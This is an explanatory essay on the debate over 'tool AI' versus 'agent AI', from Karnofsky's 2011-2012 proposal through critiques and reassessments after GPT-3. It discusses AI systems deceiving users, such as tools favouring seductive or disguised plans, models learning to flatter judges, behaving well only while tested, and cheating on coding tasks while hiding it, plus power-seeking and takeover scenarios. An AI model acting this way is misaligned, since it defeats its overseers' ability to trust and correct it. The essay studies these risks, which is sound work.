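# How the proponents and critics of tool AI judged it after GPT-3

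## What was the tool AI proposal, and what was in dispute?

Tool AI is a proposed form of advanced AI that computes answers or plans and shows them to people, who then decide whether to act. Its counterpart, agent AI, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction into the debate about AI risk in 2011 and 2012. He argued that even a very capable general AI could work like route-planning software, and that people should expect this of future AI by default. Several writers on AI risk disagreed, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen.

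Both sides were arguing about machines that nobody knew how to build. They called this artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match or exceed people across intellectual tasks in general. Existing programs could do so only in narrow fields such as chess. Both sides had evidence to discuss from 2020, when the company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a program that had learned only to predict text but could attempt a very wide range of tasks.

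### A phone call and six weeks of email

The argument began with a question about funding. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was a small Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. It worked on what it called Friendly AI, an AGI whose goals fit human wishes closely enough that people could safely let it reshape the world. In a February 2011 interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their two most impressive supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and had found none.

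Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and doubted that the categories of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what actually happened. In the published transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might do harm, for instance if the program took over the planet's matter to gain computing power. Three days later he added that someone could attach a trivial "master" program to such a machine. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the machine about which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous,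 but he thought the danger lay in its owner, who would get whatever he or she wanted.

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote his design out as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, U. For each possible action a, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data D, scores that outcome, and keeps the best action found so far. In notation, it finds

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)),

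where f is the prediction function and a ranges over all the actions under consideration. The last line reports a* to the user, and no line executes it. Karnofsky thought that only f had to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011, and he asked which function worried Tallinn.

Tallinn chose f, which he later called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He also asked whether a simple main loop would turn the program into an agent, and whether groups with competing programs would feel strong pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky answered the first question "Probably though not definitely". He agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless owner could ask for superweapon designs and win without ever letting the machine act.

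By 22 June Tallinn granted that a program of this kind was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is", but he and Karnofsky still disagreed about how likely it was. Tallinn put the chance at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would take this form, have no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky expected AGI to take this form if it arrived suddenly. He thought it even more likely that people working with narrow AIs would make the institute's research obsolete before any AGI existed.

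### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, a web forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote. In it, he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He argued that a Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster in that case above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He also objected that the institute had neglected tool AI, which would allow such testing.

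His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look again. The software doesn't act to maximise a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, so nothing leads it to trick the driver. An observer could fit such a function to its behaviour, but one can do that with any behaviour.

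Karnofsky then described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions.

| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action A gives the highest value of parameter P, using data set D | Work out which action A gives the highest value of parameter P, using data set D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would lead to on the way, which other actions also score well | Execute A |

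Step 1 is the same in both versions, so any difference in safety must come from step 2. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers could isolate step 1 as a distinct piece of code and then have the program display the result instead of acting on it. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud but could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Neither step of the tool version contains an instruction to maximise anything in the world. He wrote that describing such a program as wanting something was a category error.

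This is also how Karnofsky separated tool AI from oracle AI, an older idea for an AI that answers questions. He had met two versions of it. In one, the oracle is a hostile agent that people keep in a box and force to answer. In the other, designers give it a utility function so that it aims to answer helpfully, which he thought was about as hard as designing a Friendly AI. Both oracles have goals of their own. A tool AI has none, so it needs neither a box nor a carefully chosen goal. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not be doing so to serve a goal.

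Karnofsky anticipated three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and would therefore be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second, which others had raised with him, was that a program must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already action. He answered that a tool would use the data it was given and, where more would help, recommend collecting it and explain how. The third was that some people might build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. He allowed that this could happen, but concluded that the world would then need security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness.

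Karnofsky's proposal left room for building agents later. He expected a tool AI to help people work out how to make agents safe, and to let them test a utility function on screen before giving it to an agent.

### What a displayed plan can hide

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the two instruction sets to an example in *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012). He imagined asking a superintelligent AI, with no aims except those people give it, to prevent human suffering. Two plans score well: killing all humans, since the dead do not suffer, and curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. In his example, the agent carries out the first plan, while the tool shows both plans to the user, who picks the second.

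Armstrong then dropped the simplifications. A real search would return a very long list, with pages of ways to kill everybody, then to lobotomise everybody, then to do some mixture of the two, and the humane plans might not appear. The list would still show the user that the request was badly put and could be changed, but only if the user could recognise what the plans were. An efficient plan would read more like a series of small steps (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician) than like "kill all humans". Nobody could see from the steps where they lead, so the user would have to judge the plan by the tool's summary of it.

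The outcome then depends on what the tool counts as a good summary. If the rule is that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan that kills everyone but is summarized as "cure all humans" might pass, depending on how the designers define agreement, because nobody would be left to object. So might a plan in which the AI takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree. The designers cannot find a better rule by having people compare sample summaries, because those people do not know what the summaries describe. The designers could practise on small problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought better than nothing but weak protection.

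Armstrong also made an argument about plans that people can abandon halfway. A plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail because its users would grow suspicious after a death or two and stop. A tool that accounts for this will rank that plan low, and will rank highest the plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that the user would in effect be asking for seductive plans.

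Readers worked out in the comments that this argument depends on how the program ranks plans. It could rank them by how much P would rise if somebody carried them out, or by how much P would rise if it *displayed* them to this particular user. Under the first rule, an honest label doesn't lower a plan's rank, and mass killing appears near the top, labeled as such. Under the second, disguising a plan raises its rank whenever the user would reject the plain version. Karnofsky's tool follows the first rule, so to that extent the charge of scheming does not apply. The two rules are hard to keep separate, though, because a realistic forecast of what a plan will achieve has to include how people react to it. A summary can also mislead without any scheming, by leaving out the step that matters.

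Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, contending that the idea sounded safe only when described in English, and that turning it into mathematics would raise the same problems as Friendly AI. Karnofsky responded in the comments with a procedure for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it in readable form, using a fixed method with no utility function. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could tell what the representations inside AIXI referred to, so a printout would show little. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read Karnofsky's post in draft and conceded that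 the institute had never answered the tool argument in clear writing. In his own reply on 10 July, he sided with Yudkowsky and added that the power of agents would tempt somebody to build one.

Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the next full treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted advanced AIs into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie carries out a command, and a sovereign acts on an open-ended mandate. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises his oracle as a system that only answers questions and may or may not be an agent internally. This definition is looser than Karnofsky's usage, and later writers often treat "oracle" and "tool" as near synonyms.

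Bostrom's objection concerned how a tool AI searches for answers, before it displays any. When programmers cannot write a solution themselves, they can specify a test for success and have a powerful search look for something that passes. The search may return a solution that passes the test but that nobody would want. It may also be sophisticated enough to plan its own work. If the program calculates that more computing hardware would improve its chances, and has some way of getting it, harm can occur before the user sees an answer. Ordinary software rarely goes wrong like this, but Bostrom thought that such "creative" plans become available only once a program is capable enough, so the good record of Google Maps is limited evidence that more capable tools would be safe. Gwern quoted that remark in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argued that agents would beat tools both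 as products and as learners.

### Language models and GPT-3

All these writers had imagined a program that searches through actions and scores them. The language models that later revived their argument work differently. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is a fixed series of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers, not a programmer, and reading them does not reveal how the model reaches an answer.

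Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest stage. The model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of existing text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is smaller if the model gave the right token a probability of one half than if it gave it one hundredth. The model's predictions do not change the text it receives next. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

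In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No stored text supplies the right next word, and the score may arrive only after many steps. The model's actions also affect the situations it learns from later. A model trained this way resembles the agents of the 2012 debate more closely than one that is only pretrained, because training selects its behaviour by results. Developers commonly pretrain a base model first, then use further training that includes reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant.

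A language model on its own only returns text. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that acts on the text. If the model writes a command to search the web, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text, and calls the model again. The scaffold can also keep notes, run programs, and repeat the cycle until the task is done. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 was a scaffold in this sense, a short loop that turned answers into actions.

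GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained only by pretraining. Earlier models generally needed further training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often attempt new tasks, such as translation, simple arithmetic or answering questions, after reading an instruction and a few worked examples in its input. It was unreliable at many of them. Neither Karnofsky nor his critics had described a program like this, which had broad abilities but had never received a reward for acting in the world, and whose designers had given it no aim beyond prediction.

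### Five claims and how to test them

People who judge tool AI in hindsight often judge different claims. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a question from April 2023, treated Karnofsky's statement about the default picture of AGI as a forecast to check. He made at least four claims in his texts, including that one, and his critics added a fifth.

The possibility claim is that an AI can be generally capable without being an agent. Tallinn had already granted this in 2011, at least for the program Karnofsky sketched. The stronger default claim is that we should expect AI development to produce tool AI. Karnofsky based it on the observation that practically all software "can (and usually does)" run as a tool. The useful test of the default claim is what developers build and what people mostly do with it. Almost any system *can* run as a tool if somebody disconnects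 it from everything but a screen, so hardly any evidence could refute the claim if "can" were enough.

The safety claim is that a tool AI has no motive to deceive and is far safer than an agent AI. A system that only answers questions would count against this claim if it misled people in a consistent direction, for example towards whatever earned it high scores in training. Ordinary errors would not refute the claim. Misuse alone would not either, since Karnofsky said from the start that a tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

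The transparency claim also has two parts. The first is that working out an answer can be separated from acting on it, and the second is that the user can see the reasons. Armstrong's example mainly concerns the second part, and Bostrom's self-planning search mainly concerns the first. A system might satisfy only one part. For example, a chat program that cannot affect anything outside its window separates answering from acting quite well, but the reasons it gives may have had little to do with how it arrived at the answer.

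Critics countered with the pressure claim, that competition will turn tool AIs into agent AIs. Tallinn raised it in May 2011. A year later, readers made the same point in some of the first comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted the tool argument for separate discussion. One reader cited self-driving cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where people had already given up control to gain speed and ability. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) added that tools could become agents even without competition. The AI is itself one of the resources available to its owner, so the best plan a tool can find will often be to give the AI more to do.

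| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A system does well in many unrelated fields, though its makers never trained it to pursue goals and gave it no means of acting | Systems that only answer stay narrow, and broad ability appears only after training to act towards goals |
| Default | The leading systems, as companies sell them and people use them, mostly return answers for people to act on | Leading developers build and sell systems mainly to carry out tasks themselves |
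| Safety | Systems that only answer make mistakes without steering their users, and do clearly less harm than agents of similar ability | Systems that only answer mislead users towards some consistent end, or do as much harm as comparable agents |
| Transparency | Engineers can say where calculation ends and action begins, and the reasons on display are the ones that produced the answer | The displayed reasons omit or misstate what produced the answer, or the calculation itself has effects outside the program |
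| Pressure | Companies turn answering systems into agents and drop human approval because customers or rivals push them to | Answering systems keep their place although good agents cost about the same, or firms and laws keep human approval in force |

The results need not all favour one side. The possibility and pressure claims can both be true, in which case people could have built general tools and stopped there, but did not. The default and pressure claims conflict more directly, but each can be right for a time if tools come first and agents replace them. A verdict from 2021 and one from 2026 may therefore differ without either author having misread the evidence. The safety claim is the hardest of the five to judge because it requires comparing a tool and an agent of equal ability. If the critics are right about pressure, few developers will keep a leading system as a tool long enough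 for anyone to make that comparison.

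## Has Karnofsky judged his proposal in the light of language models?

Karnofsky does not appear to have given a direct verdict on tool AI between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and July 2025. His explicit reassessment came in September 2016, when he retreated from the proposal. Since then he has often written and spoken about related questions, such as whether AI systems have aims and whether a program that mostly predicts text would seek power. Only some of his answers fit what he argued in 2012.

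### The retreat of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had come to see AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors. He summarised the change on the organisation's blog in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and gave the full history in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

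In 2012, the tool idea was both Karnofsky's argument about how software works and his best guess at why experts ignored the Singularity Institute. Hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed the institute, so he inferred that computer scientists had a strong counterargument that they were not bothering to state. His friends in technical jobs often found the tool idea intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why future AI would consist of agents. He therefore thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably the missing counterargument.

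Karnofsky gave up that guess between 2013 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco, he got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the institute's topics, or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, and had no particular reasons for dismissing the risks. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it was widely praised, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him. He also saw no AI researcher using anything like his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it was important at all. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no hidden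 counterargument and that no academic field could claim to be expert on the subject.

He also gave two technical reasons, which carried less weight for him. Reinforcement learning looked like a framework that might let people build an effective agent much faster and more easily than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning (the training of large networks of adjustable numbers, which later produced language models) also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had assumed that people would generally be able to see this. He had known then that he might be wrong on either point but had thought it unlikely.

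Karnofsky said the tool approach might still have potential, and that he only saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible. He said he had changed his mind gradually in response to new observations, not by finding a logical error in his old view. The reasons he listed did not include a refutation of the two instruction sets by Yudkowsky, Tallinn or Armstrong.

### Which of his reasons survived GPT-3

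Language models have no bearing on why experts were silent in 2012. Karnofsky was right to stop attributing their lack of concern to the distinction between tools and agents, because a distinction that researchers don't use can't explain why they are unconcerned. But their silence was weak evidence for or against the importance of the distinction, since he had also concluded that they had barely thought about the long-run risks of AI.

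The point about reinforcement learning turned out to be the weakest. GPT-3, the first program with really wide abilities, learned from text prediction alone. The point was a natural one in 2016, when AlphaGo, which had learned partly by reinforcement, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo could only play Go. Karnofsky's 2012 instinct was more accurate than his 2016 correction on the narrow question of whether people could first build a general system that answers or one that acts.

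This does not vindicate the whole proposal, because GPT-3 was not the program Karnofsky had sketched. Developers also later used reinforcement learning after pretraining, so his 2016 worry could still be right about the finished products even if it was wrong about the route to general AI.

His point about opacity still holds. The tool proposed in 2012 was supposed to show the user its calculation. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but it writes that explanation the same way as any other text, and pretraining does not reward the model for making the explanation match its calculation. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a late 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that researchers could decode only parts of AI systems, or the whole of very small and simplified ones. He hoped for at least "basic mind-reading", meaning the ability to tell whether a system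 is deceiving people or pursuing a goal nobody intended. If AI capable of transforming the world was less than a decade away, he put the chance of achieving this in time at about 50%.

After GPT-3, Karnofsky had grounds to withdraw one of his two technical reasons and keep the other, but he does not seem to have revisited either in connection with tool AI.

### His ties to AI companies

Karnofsky had close family and financial ties to the industry when he made his later statements. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and her brother, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Both worked on GPT-3, as Karnofsky mentioned in January 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, a grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years.

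Karnofsky himself joined Anthropic in 2025. He disclosed the marriage and the stake in interviews, and said in one that year that he was not speaking for the company. His position gives him a reason to believe that the way AI companies train their models need not end badly, so his more hopeful remarks should carry somewhat less weight. But not all his remarks are convenient for his employer. In the same interview, he scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10.

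### From "wanting" to "aiming"

In 2012 Karnofsky called it a category error to describe a tool as wanting something. Ten years later, in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he used "aim" to describe what worried him about AI, because "goal" and "motivation" sounded too human. He said a system aims at a state of the world if it makes calculations, choices and plans selected to reach that state. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which aimed at checkmate without desiring it. He then imagined a user asking an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to the user's bank account to buy a great television at a great price. The assistant's possible moves include sending emails, writing code and misleading a seller.

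This definition differs from the 2012 proposal, which separated tools from agents by whether the program executes its chosen action. Deep Blue did not execute its moves in its matches against Garry Kasparov; a human operator moved the pieces. Under the 2022 definition, it has an aim because it searches for moves that lead to checkmate. Route-planning software also searches, but among far fewer and more mundane options. Karnofsky had moved closer to Bostrom, who had attributed the danger of a tool to its search.

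He moved further from his old position in a thought experiment about a system that only answers questions. A person asks it questions and rewards it when the answers seem honest and accurate. Eventually the person asks about a subject they are wrong about. As an example, Karnofsky imagined that one of his blog posts, which argued that relations between the sexes were bad before agriculture, was wrong. The system's answer contradicts the post and gives good evidence. He feels defensive and marks the answer down, then rewards the system when it agrees with him.

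Training of this kind could teach a system either to answer honestly or to work out what the judge will believe and say that. The second rule does equally well when the judge is right and better when the judge is wrong, so in the long run the training favours it. The system in this example can only give answers, and nobody wrote a goal into it, yet it learns to deceive. The argument counts against the safety claim because it describes how an answering system could acquire a reason to trick its user.

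Karnofsky's argument is about what training could produce, and he offered no experiment to support it. It also concerns training on human judgements, whereas pretraining does not use human judgements of the model's outputs.

### Limited AI

The nearest thing to tool AI in his later writing is what he called "limited AI", one of three broad hopes in his *High-level hopes* post. He compared training a system to write the code that a particular human programmer would write with training it to write whatever code achieves some goal, including code better than any human could produce. The first task leaves much less room for surprising plans, because the second encourages the system to do whatever works. He also suggested systems whose goals cover only the next few hours, that have no knowledge of human psychology, or whose goals are easy to satisfy.

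Karnofsky hoped that such systems could do research on making less limited ones safe, much the same role he had given tool AI in 2012. But unlike tool AI's limits, theirs concern what training rewards and what the system knows, so a system that imitates a programmer could run its code as well as display it.

His view of competition had changed too. In 2011 he had expected the pressure to take humans out of the loop to matter little. By 2022 he guessed that in a competitive world, unlimited systems would eventually be more powerful and useful than limited ones. He thought the outcome would depend largely on whether developers were cautious enough to stay with limited systems for a time. This is close to the critics' claim about competitive pressure, although he was writing about limits in general, not specifically about human approval of each action.

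Karnofsky used the word "tools" again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he described success as AI systems that behave as intended and act "as tools and amplifiers of humans". He was describing a good outcome that careless training could spoil, not forecasting what developers would build. In the same conversation he marvelled that GPT-3, which "just predicts the next word", could tell stories, write poetry and answer trivia questions. The possibility claim depended on just this kind of breadth. Karnofsky called the progress of such systems "kind of wild and kind of scary", but drew no lesson from it about tool AI.

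Six months later, Karnofsky was asked what kind of system reinforcement learning from human feedback produces, a method that rewards answers people prefer. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he replied that it might produce a system that does what people want, one that tricks them into thinking it does, or one that pursues something unrelated and behaves well because that currently helps it do so. He said that nobody knows which, and that both optimists and pessimists were overconfident.

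He also raised a problem with testing. An AI system might behave well in every test because it has no power yet, and differently once it has some. He named the problem after King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him best. In 2012, the chance to test and correct a tool AI had been a large part of its appeal to him.

### A scaled-up GPT-3

Karnofsky's most detailed published exchange on a system like GPT-3 was with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky wrote it up in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the text. They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues things that help with almost any goal (gaining resources, keeping options open, avoiding shutdown), and does not reliably avoid actions that are obviously unintended and harmful.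 They also agreed that rewarding AI systems for results while asking for ever more creative feats pushes them towards this combination.

Karnofsky asked whether a gentler method would avoid the problem. He proposed a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, and assumed that text prediction alone would enable it to do the work of the best AI safety researchers. A very small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, would then train it to act exactly as a particular researcher would. A perfect imitation would be safe because the researcher is safe. He reasoned that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, people could plausibly get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance was 10% or less, the world would need a breakthrough.

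Soares thought the method would very probably fail. He argued that a model can at first predict a researcher, called Alice, from shallow habits, such as moving on to another part of a network when she finishes examining one. Those habits are not enough at the frontier of knowledge, where the model must learn the general patterns that make her effective, such as finding and removing obstacles, gaining room for manoeuvre, and asking what she is really trying to achieve. Those patterns work for any goal and carry over well to new situations. Her decency is harder to learn, because a selfish Alice would have behaved in much the same way in most of the recorded situations. The model therefore becomes useless or dangerous. Soares was about 85% confident of the underlying difficulty.

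Karnofsky found this plausible and better than earlier arguments for the same conclusion, but he was not persuaded. He thought a system could do excellent research while being "dumb in many ways" and not inclined to reconsider its purposes, and that it might fairly easily learn to avoid outrageous acts. Each man's confidence rested largely on his own sense of how creative work proceeds, so the exchange settled little. But Karnofsky said Soares should revise his view if models trained roughly like those of 2023 did really useful safety research while still seeming silly in important ways. He would revise his own if AI became a frequent lead author of interesting science but produced nothing comparable on safety.

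The dispute continues the argument about whether general ability requires agency, with a language model in place of the 2012 program. But neither man was asking whether the model would be a tool, and the model they discussed imitates a researcher at work, which already involves choosing and taking steps.

Karnofsky returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that if developers only ever trained AI to predict the next word, there would be "basically no reason" to expect it to want power. Of his remarks, this comes closest to supporting his old safety claim, but it is narrower because a system can mislead its users without seeking power. Karnofsky pointed out that models were already cheating on coding tasks and disguising the result, probably because training had rewarded apparent success.

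He said that reinforcement learning adds some tendency to seek power, but how much depends on the tasks. He had once assumed that companies would tell an AI to make money by any means, let it work for a long time, and reward it for the result. He now thought he had "overly priced in" that prospect. Companies, he said, prefer the shortest tasks with the most easily checked results that serve their purpose, and they had got further with such tasks than he expected. He compared natural selection, which gave humans a lifetime to succeed by any method, with a career spent writing software for an employer. Such a career might teach a person some office politics and some cheating, but not to want to rule the world.

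Karnofsky was describing training as it stood in mid-2025, and he was not confident that this would last. Tasks might lengthen to days, and companies with many automated researchers might then turn to open-ended goals. His hope here depends on how long and how open-ended the training tasks are, whereas his hope in 2012 depended on a person reading the answer and deciding what to do. Developers could train a model entirely on short tasks and still let it act without asking anyone, so even if he is right about training, that will not show that he was right about tools.

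## Did Yudkowsky and other early critics revise their objections after GPT-3?

In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and without the self-improvement he had once stressed. He kept his objection to tool AI but changed his argument for it. In 2012 he had said a safe tool would be very hard to specify. By 2021 he was arguing that a search strong enough to find world-changing plans is dangerous even if people carry out the plans. In 2025 he and Nate Soares added that AI companies could not reliably make a docile tool even if they tried.

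### The objections of 2012

Karnofsky had written out his tool as a few lines of code. In his June 2012 reply, Yudkowsky counted four parts that each looked like a single step in the code but that nobody knew how to build. The program had to understand what the user wants, predict what an action will lead to, find a good plan without trying every possible plan, and explain the plan to the user.

Finding a plan is hard because no program can try everything. Karnofsky's code looped over all possible actions, but even route-planning software takes shortcuts, such as looking first at roads that head towards the destination. Some shortcuts save time but give a slightly worse route, so the software's recommendation depends on its shortcuts as well as its scoring rule. Yudkowsky also used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but by his account, researchers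 took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs.

Explaining the plan is hard too. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers might then score the tool on how well its users understand what will happen. In a LessWrong reader's example of how this could go wrong, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself, so the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers score only the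 outcome, the tool may tell users something false because believing it leads them to act in ways that score well. Yudkowsky said the phrase "just make suggestions" hid these possible failures, though he did not say that any of them was certain.

He concluded that building a tool would take the same specialists as building a Friendly AI, because the two would be far more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. He also denied that tool AI was the obvious design, since leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not come up with it and most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders on their own, because human advice is usually not worth the trouble of getting it.

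Yudkowsky had tried to state precisely how much safety people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but he said he had not got far. The value of Karnofsky's proposal depends largely on the answer.

In July, Muehlhauser credited Karnofsky with avoiding the common mistake of saying that everyone should just build tools. Muehlhauser argued that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had suggested using tools to make agents safe. Muehlhauser responded mainly by citing Yudkowsky's argument that the tools themselves would need Friendly AI specialists. He also cited earlier work suggesting that advanced intelligences may be goal-directed by nature.

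Language models have weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. He challenged designers to produce a specification so that he could show a neutral judge how its mathematics would kill people. GPT-3 and its successors learned to interpret ordinary requests well enough to be useful, though nobody wrote such a specification for them and he had listed this ability among four unsolved parts of the problem. His doubts about explaining a program's reasoning have held up better. In the comments in 2012, he mentioned the program that won a million-dollar Netflix prize for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its reasons would be hard to find. Karnofsky's intuition was that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did. Explaining the output of a model with billions of trained parameters is much closer to the problem Yudkowsky described.

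### Can an AI understand without pursuing goals?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, debated on the chat platform Discord how hard it is to make AI safe. Soares moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, since what he says depends on where the other person is stuck.

One assumption shaped everything Yudkowsky said about tools. He expected that, once AGI existed, the world would have at best between three months and two years before too many groups could build one that destroys it. Somebody would therefore have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop all the others. His example was releasing tiny self-replicating machines that melt the chips AI runs on. He had no plan to do this and chose it only to show how much power the task needs. An AI that safely does people's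 accounts, or even cures cancer, would not solve the problem because it would not stop the other groups.

Ngo suggested that AIs could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. Training a system to predict puts little pressure on it to develop the mechanisms that humans use to pursue goals. He offered GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after being trained to act in complex environments.

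Yudkowsky answered that a system that is very good at driving red cars will be nearly able to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one, because the two skills have so much in common. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people also share more than they appear to, and that anyone who does not know what they share will overestimate how easily a system can have one of these skills without the others.

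Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was not agentic but drew the opposite lesson. He described the model as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and suspected that adding more layers would not turn it into a true AGI because its training had not reached deep ways of solving problems. This argument was new, since the critics of 2012 had discussed programs that search through plans, and he now had to explain a program that had broad abilities without doing such a search.

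He gave another reason for expecting the first AGI to look different. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can search further ahead when given more computing time. GPT-3 had no way to do this, and he expected the dangerous system to have one. Yudkowsky was right that GPT-3 lacked something important, but developers have since added something similar to language models, the kind of model he doubted. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, can reason at greater length before it answers, and later models offer this as a setting.

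His largest concession in the dialogue was that people could plausibly build an AI with superhuman skill at formal proofs and no agency, perhaps a pattern-matcher like GPT-3 inside an outer program that directs the search. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would switch to that project at once. He did not extend this concession from mathematics to science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between, but he knew of no pivotal act that needs only such analysis.

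### The planner that is one command from acting

On 8 September Ngo brought up a system that makes better plans than any human and writes them down for people to look at, which is very close to Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show. He also saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence sending the DNA code for a tiny machine it had designed straight to a laboratory and a person retyping that code into an email.

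Ngo replied that the part of the brain that recognises objects does not seem to pursue outcomes, and asked why a planner could not be like that. Yudkowsky said this was asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is by definition a path to some outcome. Earlier he had described a time machine with no mind, which outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine wants nothing, but it would still be deadly if killing its programmers led to more paperclips. The example is a good answer to Karnofsky's 2012 remark that describing a tool as wanting something is a category error, because Yudkowsky could accept that remark and keep his objection.

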